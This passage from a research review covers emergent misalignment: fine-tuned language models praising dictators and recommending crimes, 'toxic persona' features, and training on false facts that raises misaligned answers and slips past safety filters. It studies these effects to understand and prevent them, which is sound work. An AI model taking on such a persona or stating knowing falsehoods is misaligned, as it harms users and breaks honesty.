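Scores on a broad knowledge exam and on school mathematics hardly changed. This could mean that values are entangled with one another and separate from facts, which would fit the overlap between directions for different moral concerns. However, much of the overlap could come from the training answers, since a text that expresses justice will usually express fairness too. The increase in validation is harder to explain this way because it followed training for values as different as humour and privacy.

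### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect of narrow training is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a rate of about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

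One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model has already learned from text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or reduce the effect, and found that a small amount of harmless training could reverse it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering previously well-behaved models along single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

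Nadaf found a small set of directions that distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking learning from that data altogether.

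The effect is less uniform than these results suggest. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while models trained on the version presented as teaching material gave them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, which is the reverse of the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and notes that two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

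Emergent misalignment complicates both sides of the argument about alignment by default. If a small amount of training can bring out a whole character, then training may only need to select from what the model has already learned, as Wentworth hoped. But models learn about villains as well as decent people from text, and the training in these experiments brought out a villain without mentioning one.

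### Training a model against its own beliefs

False statements of fact can have the same effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to more than 60 per cent as the training answers became more wrong.

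Absurd answers may suggest a character who is joking or lying, so the researchers also trained models on false versions of single facts about recent events. One version of the training data came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first version, misalignment correlated with how strongly a probe for truth still favoured the real fact (0.96, excluding one outlier). The two versions also differed in wording, which may account for some of the gap.

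This makes it harder to separate factual training from moral training. Teaching a model to state falsehoods about sport appears to teach it something about honesty, or about the kind of speaker it is supposed to be. Similarly, if developers train a model to call an act acceptable while it still encodes the act as wrong, the conflict might affect unrelated behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test moral claims, but researchers could use their method to train one model on false facts and another on moral claims that it rejects just as firmly, then compare how much each model's unrelated behaviour worsens.

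Screening the training data would not reliably prevent this. One safety filter flagged most of the overtly harmful financial and medical advice but at most 2.2 per cent of any set of false facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking not only whether a model repeats a new fact but also whether it represents the fact as true. A probe can check the latter fairly well, but to do the same for values, developers would first need a verdict probe that still works when the wording changes.
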